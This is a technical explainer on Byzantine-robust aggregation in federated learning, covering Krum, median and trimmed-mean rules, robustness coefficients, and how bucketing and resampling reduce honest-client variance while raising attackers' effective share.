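# Bucketing, resampling and nearest-neighbor mixing before robust aggregation

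## Why do robust aggregation rules fail when honest clients hold different data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices, such as phones and personal computers. Each device works out how the model should change to fit its own data and sends that proposed change to a central server, which combines the proposals and sends out the improved model. Because the server never receives the data, it has no direct way to check a proposal, and a faulty or hijacked device can send anything. Since 2017 researchers have developed robust aggregation rules, which replace the plain average and limit how much damage a minority of bad proposals can do. These rules work well when the honest devices hold similar data but can go badly wrong when they do not. To address this weakness, a server can first run bucketing, resampling or nearest-neighbor mixing,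 which average the proposals in groups and pass the averages to the robust rule.

### The setting

Call the participating devices clients, and let there be $n$ of them. Training runs in rounds. In round $t$ the server broadcasts the current model, a long vector of parameters $\theta_{t-1}$. Client $i$ has a loss function $L_i$, which measures how badly a model does on that client's data, and an honest client computes the gradient $\nabla L_i(\theta_{t-1})$, the vector pointing in the direction in which this loss rises fastest. It sends the server the gradient itself, or a running average of its recent gradients (its momentum), or the total change to the model after several steps of training on its own. Any of these counts as the client's update. The server aggregates the $n$ updates into one vector $R_t$ and moves the model a small step against it,

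$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\gamma R_t ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. In ordinary federated learning $R_t$ is simply the average of the updates.

Of the $n$ clients, $f$ are attackers. The literature calls them Byzantine, a term from fault-tolerant computing for a component that may behave arbitrarily. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the attackers know the server's rule and every other client's vector, and that they can work together. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) makes the same assumptions and keeps the set of attackers fixed throughout training. The server may know how many attackers to expect, but it does not know who they are. The ratio $f/n$ is the corrupted fraction, which some papers write $\delta$. It must stay below one half, because a group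 of attackers as large as the honest group could pose as the honest one.

A single attacker can ruin the plain average. Suppose nine honest clients each send the number 1 and the tenth client wants the average to be −5. It sends −59, so the ten numbers sum to −50 and average −5. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, in any number of dimensions, one attacker that knows the other clients' vectors can make any weighted sum of the updates with non-zero weights equal to any vector it chooses.

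Early work on replacing the average assumed that honest clients draw their data from one common distribution. That holds for Blanchard and colleagues and also for Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, who analyzed two of the rules below. Under this assumption honest gradients differ only through sampling noise, and a client can reduce the noise by computing its gradient on more examples. Real clients are not like that. One phone holds pictures of dogs and another pictures of receipts, and their gradients would disagree even if each client used every example it had. The usual measure of this disagreement is a number $G^2$ such that, for every model $\theta$,

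$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\left\|\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\right\|^2\le G^2 ,$$

where $L_H$ is the average loss of the honest clients. This is the heterogeneity; Karimireddy and colleagues write it $\zeta^2$. A related quantity, the honest variance, is the mean squared distance of the honest updates from their own average in one particular round. It includes sampling noise as well as heterogeneity, and it is what an aggregation rule has to cope with at the moment it runs.

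Honest clients with unusual data send unusual updates, as attackers do, so heterogeneity makes attackers harder to detect. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) traces the whole problem to the server's inability to distinguish attackers from honest clients with outlying losses.

### Four robust rules

Four rules recur throughout the literature on preprocessing. Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the updates that arrive in one round.

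Krum returns the one update that lies closest to its neighbors. If $N_j$ is the set of the $n-f$ updates nearest to $x_j$, with $x_j$ itself included, then

$$\mathrm{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=x_k,\qquad k\in\arg\min_{j}\sum_{i\in N_j}\|x_j-x_i\|^2 .$$

The score is restricted to near neighbors because two attackers could defeat a score that ran over all $n$ updates. One would send a vector large enough to drag the overall average far from the honest clients, and the other would send that average, which has the smallest sum of squared distances to all the updates. Blanchard and colleagues originally counted $n-f-2$ neighbors and needed $2f+2<n$. The version above uses a small change from *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), which extends the tolerance to any $f<n/2$.

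The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each entry of the vectors separately:

$$[\mathrm{CWMed}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_k=\mathrm{median}\left([x_1]_k,\dots,[x_n]_k\right).$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Some papers call it RFA, for robust federated averaging. For single numbers, it is the same as the ordinary median.

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)\in\arg\min_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|y-x_i\| .$$

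The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values in each coordinate, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest. With $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$ for the sorted values of one coordinate, its output there is

$$\mathrm{CWTM}=\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f}x_{(j)} .$$

Trimming deletes any attacker's value that exceeds every honest value, because such a value is among the $f$ largest, and the same goes for the lower end. As *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) explains, every surviving value therefore lies within the range of the honest values, however large the numbers the attackers send. The one-dimensional median also lies within this range. An attacker confined to the range can do little when honest clients agree closely, but when they disagree, the range is wide and a value anywhere inside it can survive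 trimming.

### Nine honest clients and no attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues show the failure with a very small example in which each client holds either +1 or −1, in nearly equal shares. With nine honest clients, five holding +1 and four holding −1, the true mean is 1/9, or about 0.11.

The median of the nine numbers is the fifth in order, which is +1. The geometric median is the same, since these are single numbers. Krum, with $f=0$, adds up each client's squared distances to all the others and returns the value with the lowest score. A client at +1 has four clients at distance 2, for a score of 16, and a client at −1 has five, for a score of 20, so Krum also returns +1. All three rules therefore return a full step in the positive direction even though the mean is roughly zero, and they would all return −1 if one client switched from +1 to −1.

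The trimmed mean does better here, but how much better depends on $f$, the number of attackers the server allows for. With $f=0$, it trims nothing and returns 1/9. With $f=2$, it drops two values from each end, keeps three +1s and two −1s, and returns 1/5. With $f=4$, only one value is left, and the result is +1 again.

Medians and Krum each find a typical client, in different ways, but training needs the average client. The two are nearly the same when all clients draw from one distribution and the noise is modest. If about half the clients send +1 and the rest send −1, however, no client is typical. Every client is about a full unit from the mean, so any rule that returns some client's value is wrong by about that much. In training, the larger group then determines each step and the smaller group's data have no effect. On handwritten digits with very unequal class sizes and no attackers,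 Krum and both medians reached at most about 90% accuracy, while plain averaging reached nearly 99%. Computing gradients on more examples does not help, because it reduces sampling noise but not the difference between the groups.

Training naturally produces something close to a near-perfect split. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) observe in *Fall of Empires* that as training converges, the mean gradient shrinks toward zero while the individual gradients stay spread around it. In their example, the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. They also prove a general version for the largest tolerable number of attackers, $n-2f=1$. Attackers can make the median point against the true gradient on average once every coordinate of the mean gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$, where $\sigma$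 is the smallest standard deviation of the honest gradients in any coordinate. Their clients differ only by noise, but with heterogeneous clients the same situation arises without any noise. At the model that is best for all clients jointly, the honest gradients sum to zero, but each client's gradient may still be large. The gradients then pull in opposing directions, and the median falls on one side.

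### Measuring robustness

To compare the rules, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a single number, the robustness coefficient $\kappa$. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for all vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every subset $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\left\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\right\|^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average over $S$. The condition covers every subset because any $n-f$ of the clients might be the honest ones. On the left stands the rule's squared error as an estimate of the honest average, and on the right $\kappa$ times the honest variance. Smaller is better. In the nine-client example the squared error is $(8/9)^2=64/81$ and the honest variance is $80/81$, so the ratio for Krum and both medians is 0.8.

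The coefficient $\kappa$ also limits what training can achieve. Allouah and colleagues prove that $T$ rounds of gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, full gradients and a suitable learning rate reach a model at which the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient is at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/T$. More rounds reduce the second term but not $4\kappa G^2$, in which $\kappa$ measures the rule's weakness and $G^2$ measures the clients' disagreement.

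These are the values that Allouah and colleagues prove for the four rules, with the resulting numbers for 100 clients:

| Rule | Proved $\kappa$ | $f=1$ | $f=10$ | $f=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 0.06 | 0.84 | 7.9 |
| Krum | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 6.1 | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| Geometric median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.1 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
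| Coordinate-wise median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 4.1 | 5.1 | 12.3 |

As the fraction of attackers $f/n$ goes to zero, so does the trimmed mean's coefficient, while the others level off at 6 and 4. These values are upper bounds, so a better proof might lower them. But the ±1 example gives a lower bound, which shows that no proof can bring them to zero.

Suppose half of the $n-f$ honest clients hold −1, the other half hold +1, and every attacker sends +1. The +1s are then in the majority, so Krum and both medians return +1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 1, and $\kappa$ must be at least 1. If $n-f$ is odd, the halves differ by one client and the ratio is slightly lower, but Allouah and colleagues show that it never falls below 1/3. The number of attackers hardly matters, because a single attacker can break an even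 split and move the output by a full unit, whether there are 100 honest clients or a million.

On the same 101 numbers, the trimmed mean drops one value from each end and averages fifty +1s and forty-nine −1s, which gives 1/99. In general, the rule keeps $n-2f$ values. At most $f$ of them come from attackers, and the rule drops at most $2f$ honest values, so the kept set and the honest set differ in at most $3f$ places. For each attacker's value that survives, the rule has dropped honest values on both sides of it, and at least one of these is at least as far from the honest mean. The error is therefore a sum of at most $3f$ terms, whose sizes are limited by the honest spread, divided by $n-2f$. Squaring it and collecting terms gives the entry in the table. Averaging over many clients dilutes a few wrong terms, which a rule that picks one middle value cannot do.

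This advantage is proved only when attackers make up less than about 11% of the clients. Below that share, the trimmed mean's upper bound on $\kappa$ is less than 1, which is the lower bound for Krum and the medians when $n-f$ is even. Above it, the proofs no longer separate the rules, and at 30% the table gives the trimmed mean a coefficient of nearly 8. No rule can achieve a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, so the trimmed mean's dependence on $f$ is already of the best possible order when $f/n$ is bounded away from one half.

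Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, conclude that several coefficients that earlier work treated as tight are loose. They define $\kappa^*$ as the smallest coefficient that works for a given rule, so it depends on the rule and not on the proof used to bound it. For Krum, they lower the upper bound slightly, to $(\sqrt2+1)^2\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$, and use a variant of the same two-camp construction to raise the lower bound to $\frac{n-2}{n-2f+2}$ for even $n$. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, Krum's true coefficient is therefore between about 1.2 and 6.6. Allouah and colleagues had claimed tightness only in order of magnitude in their proofs, and that claim still holds because Krum's coefficient stays near a constant when $f$ is small. The exact values for the two medians and the trimmed mean remain open.

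### Every round, or rounds on average

Karimireddy and colleagues had earlier defined robustness differently, and the difference matters for any method that shuffles clients at random. They treat the updates as random vectors and suppose that any two fixed honest ones lie, in expectation, within squared distance $\rho^2$ of each other. A rule with output $\hat x$ is then a $(\delta_{\max},c)$-robust aggregator if, for every corrupted fraction $\delta\le\delta_{\max}$,

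$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\hat x-\bar x\right\|^2\le c\,\delta\rho^2 ,$$

where $\bar x$ is the honest average. They also require the rule to work without knowing $\rho$, since the spread of the updates changes during training.

This definition depends on the corrupted fraction $\delta$. With no attackers, $\delta=0$ and the rule must return the true average exactly, so Krum and both medians fail the definition on the nine clients above. Karimireddy and colleagues' definition shows only that these rules fail, whereas the coefficient $\kappa$ measures how robust they are. Allouah and colleagues prove that an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule meets the earlier definition with $c=\kappa n/(2f)$. For 100 clients and one attacker, $c$ is about 3 for the trimmed mean and about 300 for Krum. To keep $c$ constant as attackers become rare, $\kappa$ has to fall in proportion to $f/n$.

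The converse does not hold, because the definition in expectation bounds only an average. A procedure that is perfect in 99 rounds out of 100 and misses by 10 in the remaining one has a mean squared error of 1, which that definition may well accept. The coefficient $\kappa$ has to cover the bad round, where the squared error is 100. Karimireddy and colleagues average over the randomness in the updates and in the server's own choices, so an unlucky shuffle counts only in proportion to its probability, whereas a bound on $\kappa$ holds for every input, including unlucky ones. The average may be more relevant to a training run of many rounds, but bounding it is a weaker guarantee, so a comparison between methods has to track which guarantee each theorem provides.

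### The attacks that experiments use

In the lower-bound argument the attackers did nothing more than copy honest clients who held +1. Karimireddy and colleagues turned that idea into a practical attack, and it is one of five that recur in tests of these methods:

- Mimic: all attackers copy the update of one chosen honest client, so that this client's data weigh too much and there is no false vector to filter out.
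- "A little is enough", from Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*: the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates in each coordinate and all send the mean shifted by a small multiple of the deviation, which keeps them inside the honest spread.
- Inner-product manipulation, also called "fall of empires" after the paper by Xie and colleagues: the attackers send a negative multiple of the honest average, so that the combined vector points against the true gradient.
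- Sign flipping or bit flipping: an attacker computes a gradient and sends its negative.
- Label flipping: an attacker computes its updates in the normal way on wrongly labeled data, for instance with every digit $y$ relabeled as $9-y$.

Heterogeneity makes the subtler attacks stronger. Baruch and colleagues calculate that, if updates are normally distributed, 24 attackers among 50 clients can shift their values by 1.75 standard deviations and still be likely to control the median. This shift is measured in standard deviations of the honest updates, so doubling that standard deviation doubles how far the attackers can shift their values.

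### Making honest updates more alike

The error bound has two factors, $\kappa$ and the honest variance. A better rule lowers $\kappa$. A server can also keep the same rule and reduce the variance of its inputs by replacing individual updates with averages of several. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) names bucketing and nearest-neighbor mixing as the steps proposed for this purpose. Bucketing randomly divides the updates into small groups and averages each group, while nearest-neighbor mixing replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it.

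Averaging clients in random pairs before aggregation could help because it reduces the variance among honest inputs. If half of a large group of honest clients send +1 and half send −1, about a quarter of the pairs average to +1, a quarter to −1, and half to 0. The variance falls from 1 to about 1/2, and the median of the pair averages is almost always 0, the honest mean. However, an attacker's vector can also be paired with an honest client's, which corrupts their average.

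## How do bucketing and resampling work, and what do they guarantee?

Bucketing extends the random pairs to groups of any size $s$. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Resampling*, first proposed a slightly more elaborate version, and the same three researchers simplified it when they revised the paper and put "Bucketing" in its title. Nothing changes for the clients. In each round the server does the following:

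1. It puts the $n$ clients in a random order.
2. It cuts the shuffled list into $m=\lceil n/s\rceil$ buckets of $s$ clients each. The last bucket is smaller if $s$ does not divide $n$.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket, which gives $y_i=\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{k\in B_i}x_k$ for bucket $B_i$.
4. It runs its usual robust rule on $y_1,\dots,y_m$ in place of the original updates.

With $s=1$ the procedure only reorders the updates, and with $s=n$ it is the plain average.

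In the earlier example, five of the nine honest clients send +1 and four send −1. Their mean is 1/9, but their median is +1. With $s=3$, the median is taken over three bucket averages, each equal to −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. Of the 126 equally likely ways to place the five +1s among the nine positions, 99 give a median of 1/3 and 27 give −1/3. The mean squared error drops from about 0.79 to about 0.08.

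The effect is easy to observe with Krum because it returns one of its inputs, so an experimenter can count how often it uses each client's update. Karimireddy and colleagues did this with 20 clients, a few of them label-flipping attackers. Without bucketing, Krum selected an attacker's update almost every time. With buckets of two and then three, its selections were spread more evenly over the clients.

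### The earlier version: resampling

Resampling makes $s$ copies of every update and randomly splits the $sn$ copies into $n$ groups of $s$, so the robust rule still receives $n$ vectors. In the original algorithm, the server fills each group by drawing clients at random and skips any client it has already drawn $s$ times. This cap keeps each attacker in at most $s$ groups, so $f$ attackers reach at most $sf$ of the $n$ groups, the same share as $f$ out of $n/s$ buckets.

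Bucketing and resampling reduce the variance by nearly the same amount. When every client is honest, He and colleagues show that the variance of one resampled average is $\frac{n-1}{sn-1}$ times that of the original updates. For 25 clients and $s=2$, this factor is 24/49, or 0.490. A bucket of two reduces the variance slightly more because it cannot contain the same update twice. The usual formula for sampling without replacement gives a factor of 23/48, or 0.479.

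The revised paper compares bucketing and resampling in training, with 24 clients, three attackers and the geometric median as the base rule. Training converged at almost the same rate with both methods, and the authors preferred bucketing because it leaves the rule fewer vectors to process. With 24 clients and $s=2$, for example, Krum compares 66 pairs of vectors after bucketing and 276 after resampling.

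The first version also had a much weaker theorem. It covered only Krum, required $2sf+3\le n$, and assumed that at every model $\theta$

$$\eta\,\sqrt d\;\sigma(\theta)\le\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|\,\sin\alpha$$

for some fixed angle $\alpha$ below 90 degrees. Here $d$ is the number of model parameters, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest averages after resampling, and $\eta$ is a factor that depends on $n$ and $sf$. With 25 clients, five attackers and $s=2$, $\eta$ is about 32. Its size is not even the main difficulty. At the best joint model the right-hand side is zero, so $\sigma$ has to be zero as well, which means that all honest clients must agree there. Clients with different data generally do not, so the assumption rules out most of the cases that resampling was meant to handle. The theorem for bucketing does without it.

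### Two relatives: median-of-means and buffered training

Allouah and colleagues call bucketing reminiscent of the median-of-means estimator, which predates federated learning and estimates a mean from data that contain occasional extreme values. The estimator splits the sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Averaging brings most groups close to the true mean, so the median is close to it too, even if extreme values distort a few of the averages.

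Bucketing needs the shuffle because clients with different data are not interchangeable. If all the data points came from one distribution, any split would work. Before the server draws the random order, each place in an attacker-free bucket is equally likely to go to any honest client, so all full attacker-free buckets have the same distribution.

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) applies grouping to a different problem, training without waiting for slow clients. In its method, BASGD, the server keeps several buffers and adds each arriving gradient to one of them. According to the survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), once every buffer has changed since the last step, the server can apply a robust rule to the buffers and take the next step. Like bucketing, BASGD works with various aggregation rules.

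BASGD and bucketing differ mainly in how often the groups change. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, BASGD reassigns clients to buffers only when a timer passes a threshold, whereas bucketing reshuffles them every round. The buffer averages therefore need not have the same distribution, and an unrepresentative grouping can persist. Suppose the nine clients fell into one group with three +1s and two groups with one +1 each. If the groups stayed fixed, the median would be −1/3 in every round and the model would keep moving the wrong way. With reshuffling, this happens in about one round in five, and the median is 4/21 on average, or about 0.19. This is above the true mean of 0.11 but has the right sign.

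### The variance lemma

The theory of bucketing rests on one lemma. As in the definition of a $(\delta_{\max},c)$-robust aggregator, let $\rho^2$ be a bound on the expected squared distance between any two fixed honest updates, and let $\delta$ be the corrupted fraction. The lemma has three parts: at least $m(1-\delta s)$ of the $m$ buckets contain no attacker, the average of each such bucket has expected value $\bar x$ (the honest average), and any two of them satisfy

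$$\mathbb{E}\|y_i-y_j\|^2\le\frac{\rho^2}{s}.$$

The first part holds because each of the $\delta n$ attackers is in exactly one bucket, so attackers can spoil at most $\delta n\le\delta s m$ buckets. The second holds because the shuffle makes each place in an attacker-free bucket equally likely to hold any honest client.

The paper gives the third part in a single line, but it is worth writing out. Let one bucket hold the honest clients $a_1,\dots,a_s$ and the other $b_1,\dots,b_s$. Pair them off in order:

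$$y_i-y_j=\frac1s\sum_{k=1}^{s}\left(x_{a_k}-x_{b_k}\right).$$

Squaring the length of this sum gives $s$ squared distances, one for each pair, and a number of cross products between different pairs. The cross products average to zero. To see why, take two pairs and swap the two clients of the second pair between the buckets. The shuffle is just as likely to produce this arrangement as the original one, and the swap reverses the sign of the second difference without touching the first. Only the $s$ squared distances remain, each with an expected value of at most $\rho^2$:

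$$\mathbb{E}\|y_i-y_j\|^2=\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_{k=1}^{s}\mathbb{E}\left\|x_{a_k}-x_{b_k}\right\|^2\le\frac{1}{s^2}\cdot s\rho^2=\frac{\rho^2}{s}.$$

The argument assumes full buckets. If a server puts 25 clients into pairs, the thirteenth bucket holds a single update and gets no reduction.

The expectation is over the server's shuffle and any sampling noise, so a particular shuffle can do much worse. Suppose four honest clients send +1, +1, −1 and −1. The mean squared distance between two different clients chosen at random is 8/3, so the lemma guarantees 4/3 for buckets of two. Two out of every three shuffles pair unlike clients, and both averages are then 0. The rest pair like clients, which gives averages of +1 and −1 at squared distance 4. The mean is 4/3, as guaranteed, but in one round out of three bucketing achieves nothing. Allouah and colleagues object to bucketing for this reason.

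### From the lemma to an error bound

The main theorem for bucketing, Theorem I of Karimireddy and colleagues, chooses the bucket size according to how many attackers there are:

$$s=\left\lfloor\frac{\delta_{\max}}{\delta}\right\rfloor ,$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest share of spoiled inputs that the proof for the base rule can handle. Grouping can multiply the attackers' share by as much as $s$, and this choice keeps it at or below $\delta_{\max}$. Leaving the rounding aside, the lemma then bounds the squared distance between good buckets by $\rho^2/s=\delta\rho^2/\delta_{\max}$. The fewer attackers there are, the larger the buckets can be and the closer together the rule's honest inputs lie. If the base rule's squared error is at most a constant times this spread, it follows that

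$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat x-\bar x\|^2\le c\,\delta\rho^2 ,$$

where $\hat x$ is the rule's output. Krum and the two medians fail this requirement on their own but meet it after bucketing. With $\nu$ as a positive safety margin that the user chooses, the proofs give these constants:

| Base rule | $\delta_{\max}$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | $\frac14-\nu$ | $\frac{4}{3\nu(1/4-\nu)}$ |
| Geometric median | $\frac12-\nu$ | $\frac{1}{\nu^2(1/2-\nu)}$ |
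| Coordinate-wise median | $\frac12-\nu$ | $\frac{d}{\nu^2(1/2-\nu)}$ |

The proofs use $s=\delta_{\max}/\delta$ without rounding. Rounding down to a whole number can at most double $c$.

For the two medians, the table has $\nu^2$ where the paper has $\nu$. The paper's error is in the last step of its proof for the geometric median, which Karimireddy and colleagues adapt from earlier work on that estimator.

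Call the geometric median of the bucket averages $y^\star$. Let $\tilde G$ be the set of attacker-free buckets and $\tilde B$ the set of spoiled ones. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|y^\star-y_i\|\ge\|y^\star-\bar x\|-\|y_i-\bar x\|\quad\text{for } i\in\tilde G,$$

$$\|y^\star-y_j\|\ge\|y_j-\bar x\|-\|y^\star-\bar x\|\quad\text{for } j\in\tilde B.$$

Adding these up over all buckets gives a lower bound on the total distance from $y^\star$ to the inputs. There is also an upper bound, because $y^\star$ minimizes the total distance and so cannot do worse than $\bar x$. When the two are combined, the distances from $\bar x$ to the spoiled buckets appear on both sides and cancel. It therefore makes no difference how far away the attackers have moved those buckets. What is left is

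$$\|y^\star-\bar x\|\le\frac{2}{|\tilde G|-|\tilde B|}\sum_{i\in\tilde G}\|y_i-\bar x\| .$$

Next, square both sides and take expectations. By the lemma, each good bucket lies within an expected squared distance $\tilde\rho^2=\delta\rho^2/\delta_{\max}$ of $\bar x$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\|y^\star-\bar x\|^2\le\frac{4|\tilde G|^2}{(|\tilde G|-|\tilde B|)^2}\,\tilde\rho^2 .$$

At most $m(\frac12-\nu)$ buckets are spoiled, so the good ones outnumber them by at least $2\nu m$. There are at most $m$ good buckets, and the right-hand side is therefore at most $\tilde\rho^2/\nu^2$. The paper reaches this expression too. Substituting $\tilde\rho^2=\delta\rho^2/(\frac12-\nu)$ then gives

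$$\mathbb{E}\|y^\star-\bar x\|^2\le\frac{1}{\nu^2(\frac12-\nu)}\,\delta\rho^2 ,$$

whereas the printed result has only one factor of $\nu$.

The correction does not change the form of the theorem, since $\nu$ is fixed and the error is still proportional to $\delta\rho^2$. It does increase the constants. For $\delta_{\max}=0.4$, $c$ is 250 instead of the printed formula's 25, and its smallest possible value over all choices of $\nu$ is 54 instead of 16. The paper's remark that the geometric median has a better guarantee than Krum still holds, because the geometric median's constant is smaller at every $\delta_{\max}$ below 1/4.

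These are loose bounds. An honest client picked at random has a mean squared error of at most $\rho^2/2$, and $54\,\delta\rho^2$ is smaller than that only when fewer than about 1% of the clients are attackers. The theorem is more informative about how the error scales. The same proof works for any bucket size with $s\delta<\frac12$ and gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|y^\star-\bar x\|^2\le\frac{\rho^2}{s\left(\frac12-s\delta\right)^2} .$$

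With 100 clients and one attacker, this bound falls from $4.2\rho^2$ without bucketing to $0.56\rho^2$ with five buckets of 20. With ten attackers, buckets of two lower it only from $6.3\rho^2$ to $5.6\rho^2$, and buckets of four raise it to $25\rho^2$. The proof therefore supports large buckets when attackers are rare, but gives little reason to use bucketing with the geometric median once attackers make up about a tenth of the clients.

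### The limits for Krum and the coordinate-wise median

Krum needs a different proof because its choice of bucket depends on the bucket averages. The lemma covers two buckets fixed in advance, and a bucket selected for its position may not behave like a typical one. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the farthest of the $m$ good buckets can have an expected squared distance from the mean of order $m\rho^2/s$, so a bound that allows for the worst choice would be larger by a factor of about $m$. They note that the original analysis of Krum overlooked this dependence. Their proof avoids the factor $m$ by comparing the selected bucket's score with the scores of the good buckets, over sets containing three quarters of the inputs, but it works only while fewer than a quarter of the buckets are spoiled.

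The factor $d$ in the bound for the coordinate-wise median would make the bound useless for a neural network with millions of parameters, but it comes from a loose step. The proof treats each coordinate as a separate one-dimensional median, uses the squared distance for the whole vector to bound the error in each one, and adds up the $d$ terms. The squared distances in the individual coordinates sum to the squared distance for the whole vector, so using each coordinate's own squared distance gives a total of $\tilde\rho^2/\nu^2$, the same as for the geometric median.

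The later analysis by Allouah and colleagues, based on the coefficient $\kappa$, has neither restriction. Their $\kappa$ for the coordinate-wise median does not depend on the dimension, and their $\kappa$ for Krum is finite whenever $f<n/2$. Krum applied to $m$ bucket averages therefore has a finite $\kappa$ as long as fewer than half of the buckets contain an attacker.

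## How much does grouping raise the attackers' share?

A single attacker is enough to spoil a bucket of any size. Suppose the other $s-1$ clients in the bucket send updates that add up to $h$. An attacker that wants the bucket's average to equal $v$ sends

$$s\,v-h .$$

In a bucket of three with honest updates +1 and −1, an attacker can move the average to 10 by sending 30. If the server shuffles only after the updates have arrived, the attacker does not know who will share its bucket, so it cannot set the average to exactly $v$. It can still push the average as far as it likes in any direction, which is enough to defeat a median once most buckets contain an attacker.

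Averaging weakens attackers that ignore it. To move a bucket's average by some distance, an attacker has to move its own vector $s$ times as far. An attack tuned to stay just inside the spread of the honest vectors is therefore weaker, but attackers that know the server uses buckets can scale it up.

### Counting the spoiled buckets

Since each attacker is in only one bucket, $f$ attackers can spoil at most $f$ of the $m=\lceil n/s\rceil$ buckets. The share of the robust rule's inputs that attackers can set at will is the effective corrupted fraction. In the worst case, where every attacker has a bucket to itself, this is

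$$\frac{f}{m}\le\frac{sf}{n} .$$

That is at most $s$ times the original share.

Karimireddy and colleagues ran several of their experiments with 25 clients, five of them attackers. With $s=2$ there are 13 buckets, and attackers can spoil five of them, or 38%. With $s=3$ there are nine buckets, so attackers can spoil a majority. For Krum, the paper's theorem requires fewer than a quarter of the buckets to contain an attacker, so it doesn't cover even $s=2$. The theorem's formula for the bucket size gives $s=1$ here. The later bound on Krum's $\kappa$ does cover five spoiled buckets out of 13.

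Resampling has the same drawback, since $f$ attackers can reach $sf$ of the $n$ groups. With 25 clients and five attackers, that is 10 of 25 groups (40%) for $s=2$ and 15 of 25 (60%) for $s=3$. The shares for bucketing are slightly lower, at 38% and 56%, only because 25 clients do not divide evenly and the leftover client adds one more bucket. The original theorem for resampling requires $2sf+3\le n$, which allows $s=2$ here but excludes $s=3$.

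### The largest safe bucket

No robust rule can give a guarantee unless more than half of its inputs are honest. The server therefore needs $\lceil n/s\rceil>2f$. Since $2f$ is a whole number, this is the same as $n/s>2f$, or

$$s<\frac{n}{2f} .$$

Allouah and colleagues give the largest bucket size as $\lfloor n/(2f)\rfloor$, which agrees with the strict inequality except when $2f$ divides $n$. For instance, with 100 clients and ten attackers, the formula gives $s=5$, which makes 20 buckets. The attackers can spoil ten of these, and attackers who control half of the inputs can defeat any rule. The largest size that is safe in every shuffle is therefore 4.

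Pairs have a worst-case guarantee only while attackers make up less than 25% of the clients, groups of three below about 17%, and groups of five below 10%. Since the group size $s$ must stay below $n/(2f)$, grouping cannot reduce the variance to less than about $2f/n$ of its original value. With 1% attackers this allows a large reduction, but with 20% it allows only pairs, which halve the variance.

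With 17 clients and six attackers, the formula gives a bucket size of $\lfloor 17/12\rfloor=1$, so the server only shuffles the updates. Allouah and colleagues used this formula to set the bucket size in tests with 17 clients and four, six or eight attackers. Their "bucketing" results for six and eight attackers are therefore results for the robust rule alone. They show that bucketing offers no benefit in this range, but not how badly larger buckets would perform.

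### What a typical shuffle does

The worst case requires every attacker to land in a different bucket, which might seem unlikely. But when attackers are few compared with the buckets, they seldom collide, and a typical shuffle is not much better than the worst one. A full bucket escapes all attackers with probability

$$\binom{n-f}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s} .$$

For $n=100$, $f=10$ and $s=5$ this is about 0.58, so attackers spoil 8.3 of the 20 buckets on average. The chance that they spoil exactly ten is

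$$\binom{20}{10}5^{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx 0.10 .$$

The same kind of counting gives the other rows below.

| Clients | Attackers | $s$ | Buckets | Spoiled, at most | Spoiled, on average | Rounds with half or more spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 5 | 4.6 | none |
| 25 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4.2 | 36% |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 25 | 10 | 8.7 | none |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 8.3 | 10% |
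| 20 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 3.7 | none |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 52% |
| 20 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 5.2 | 87% |

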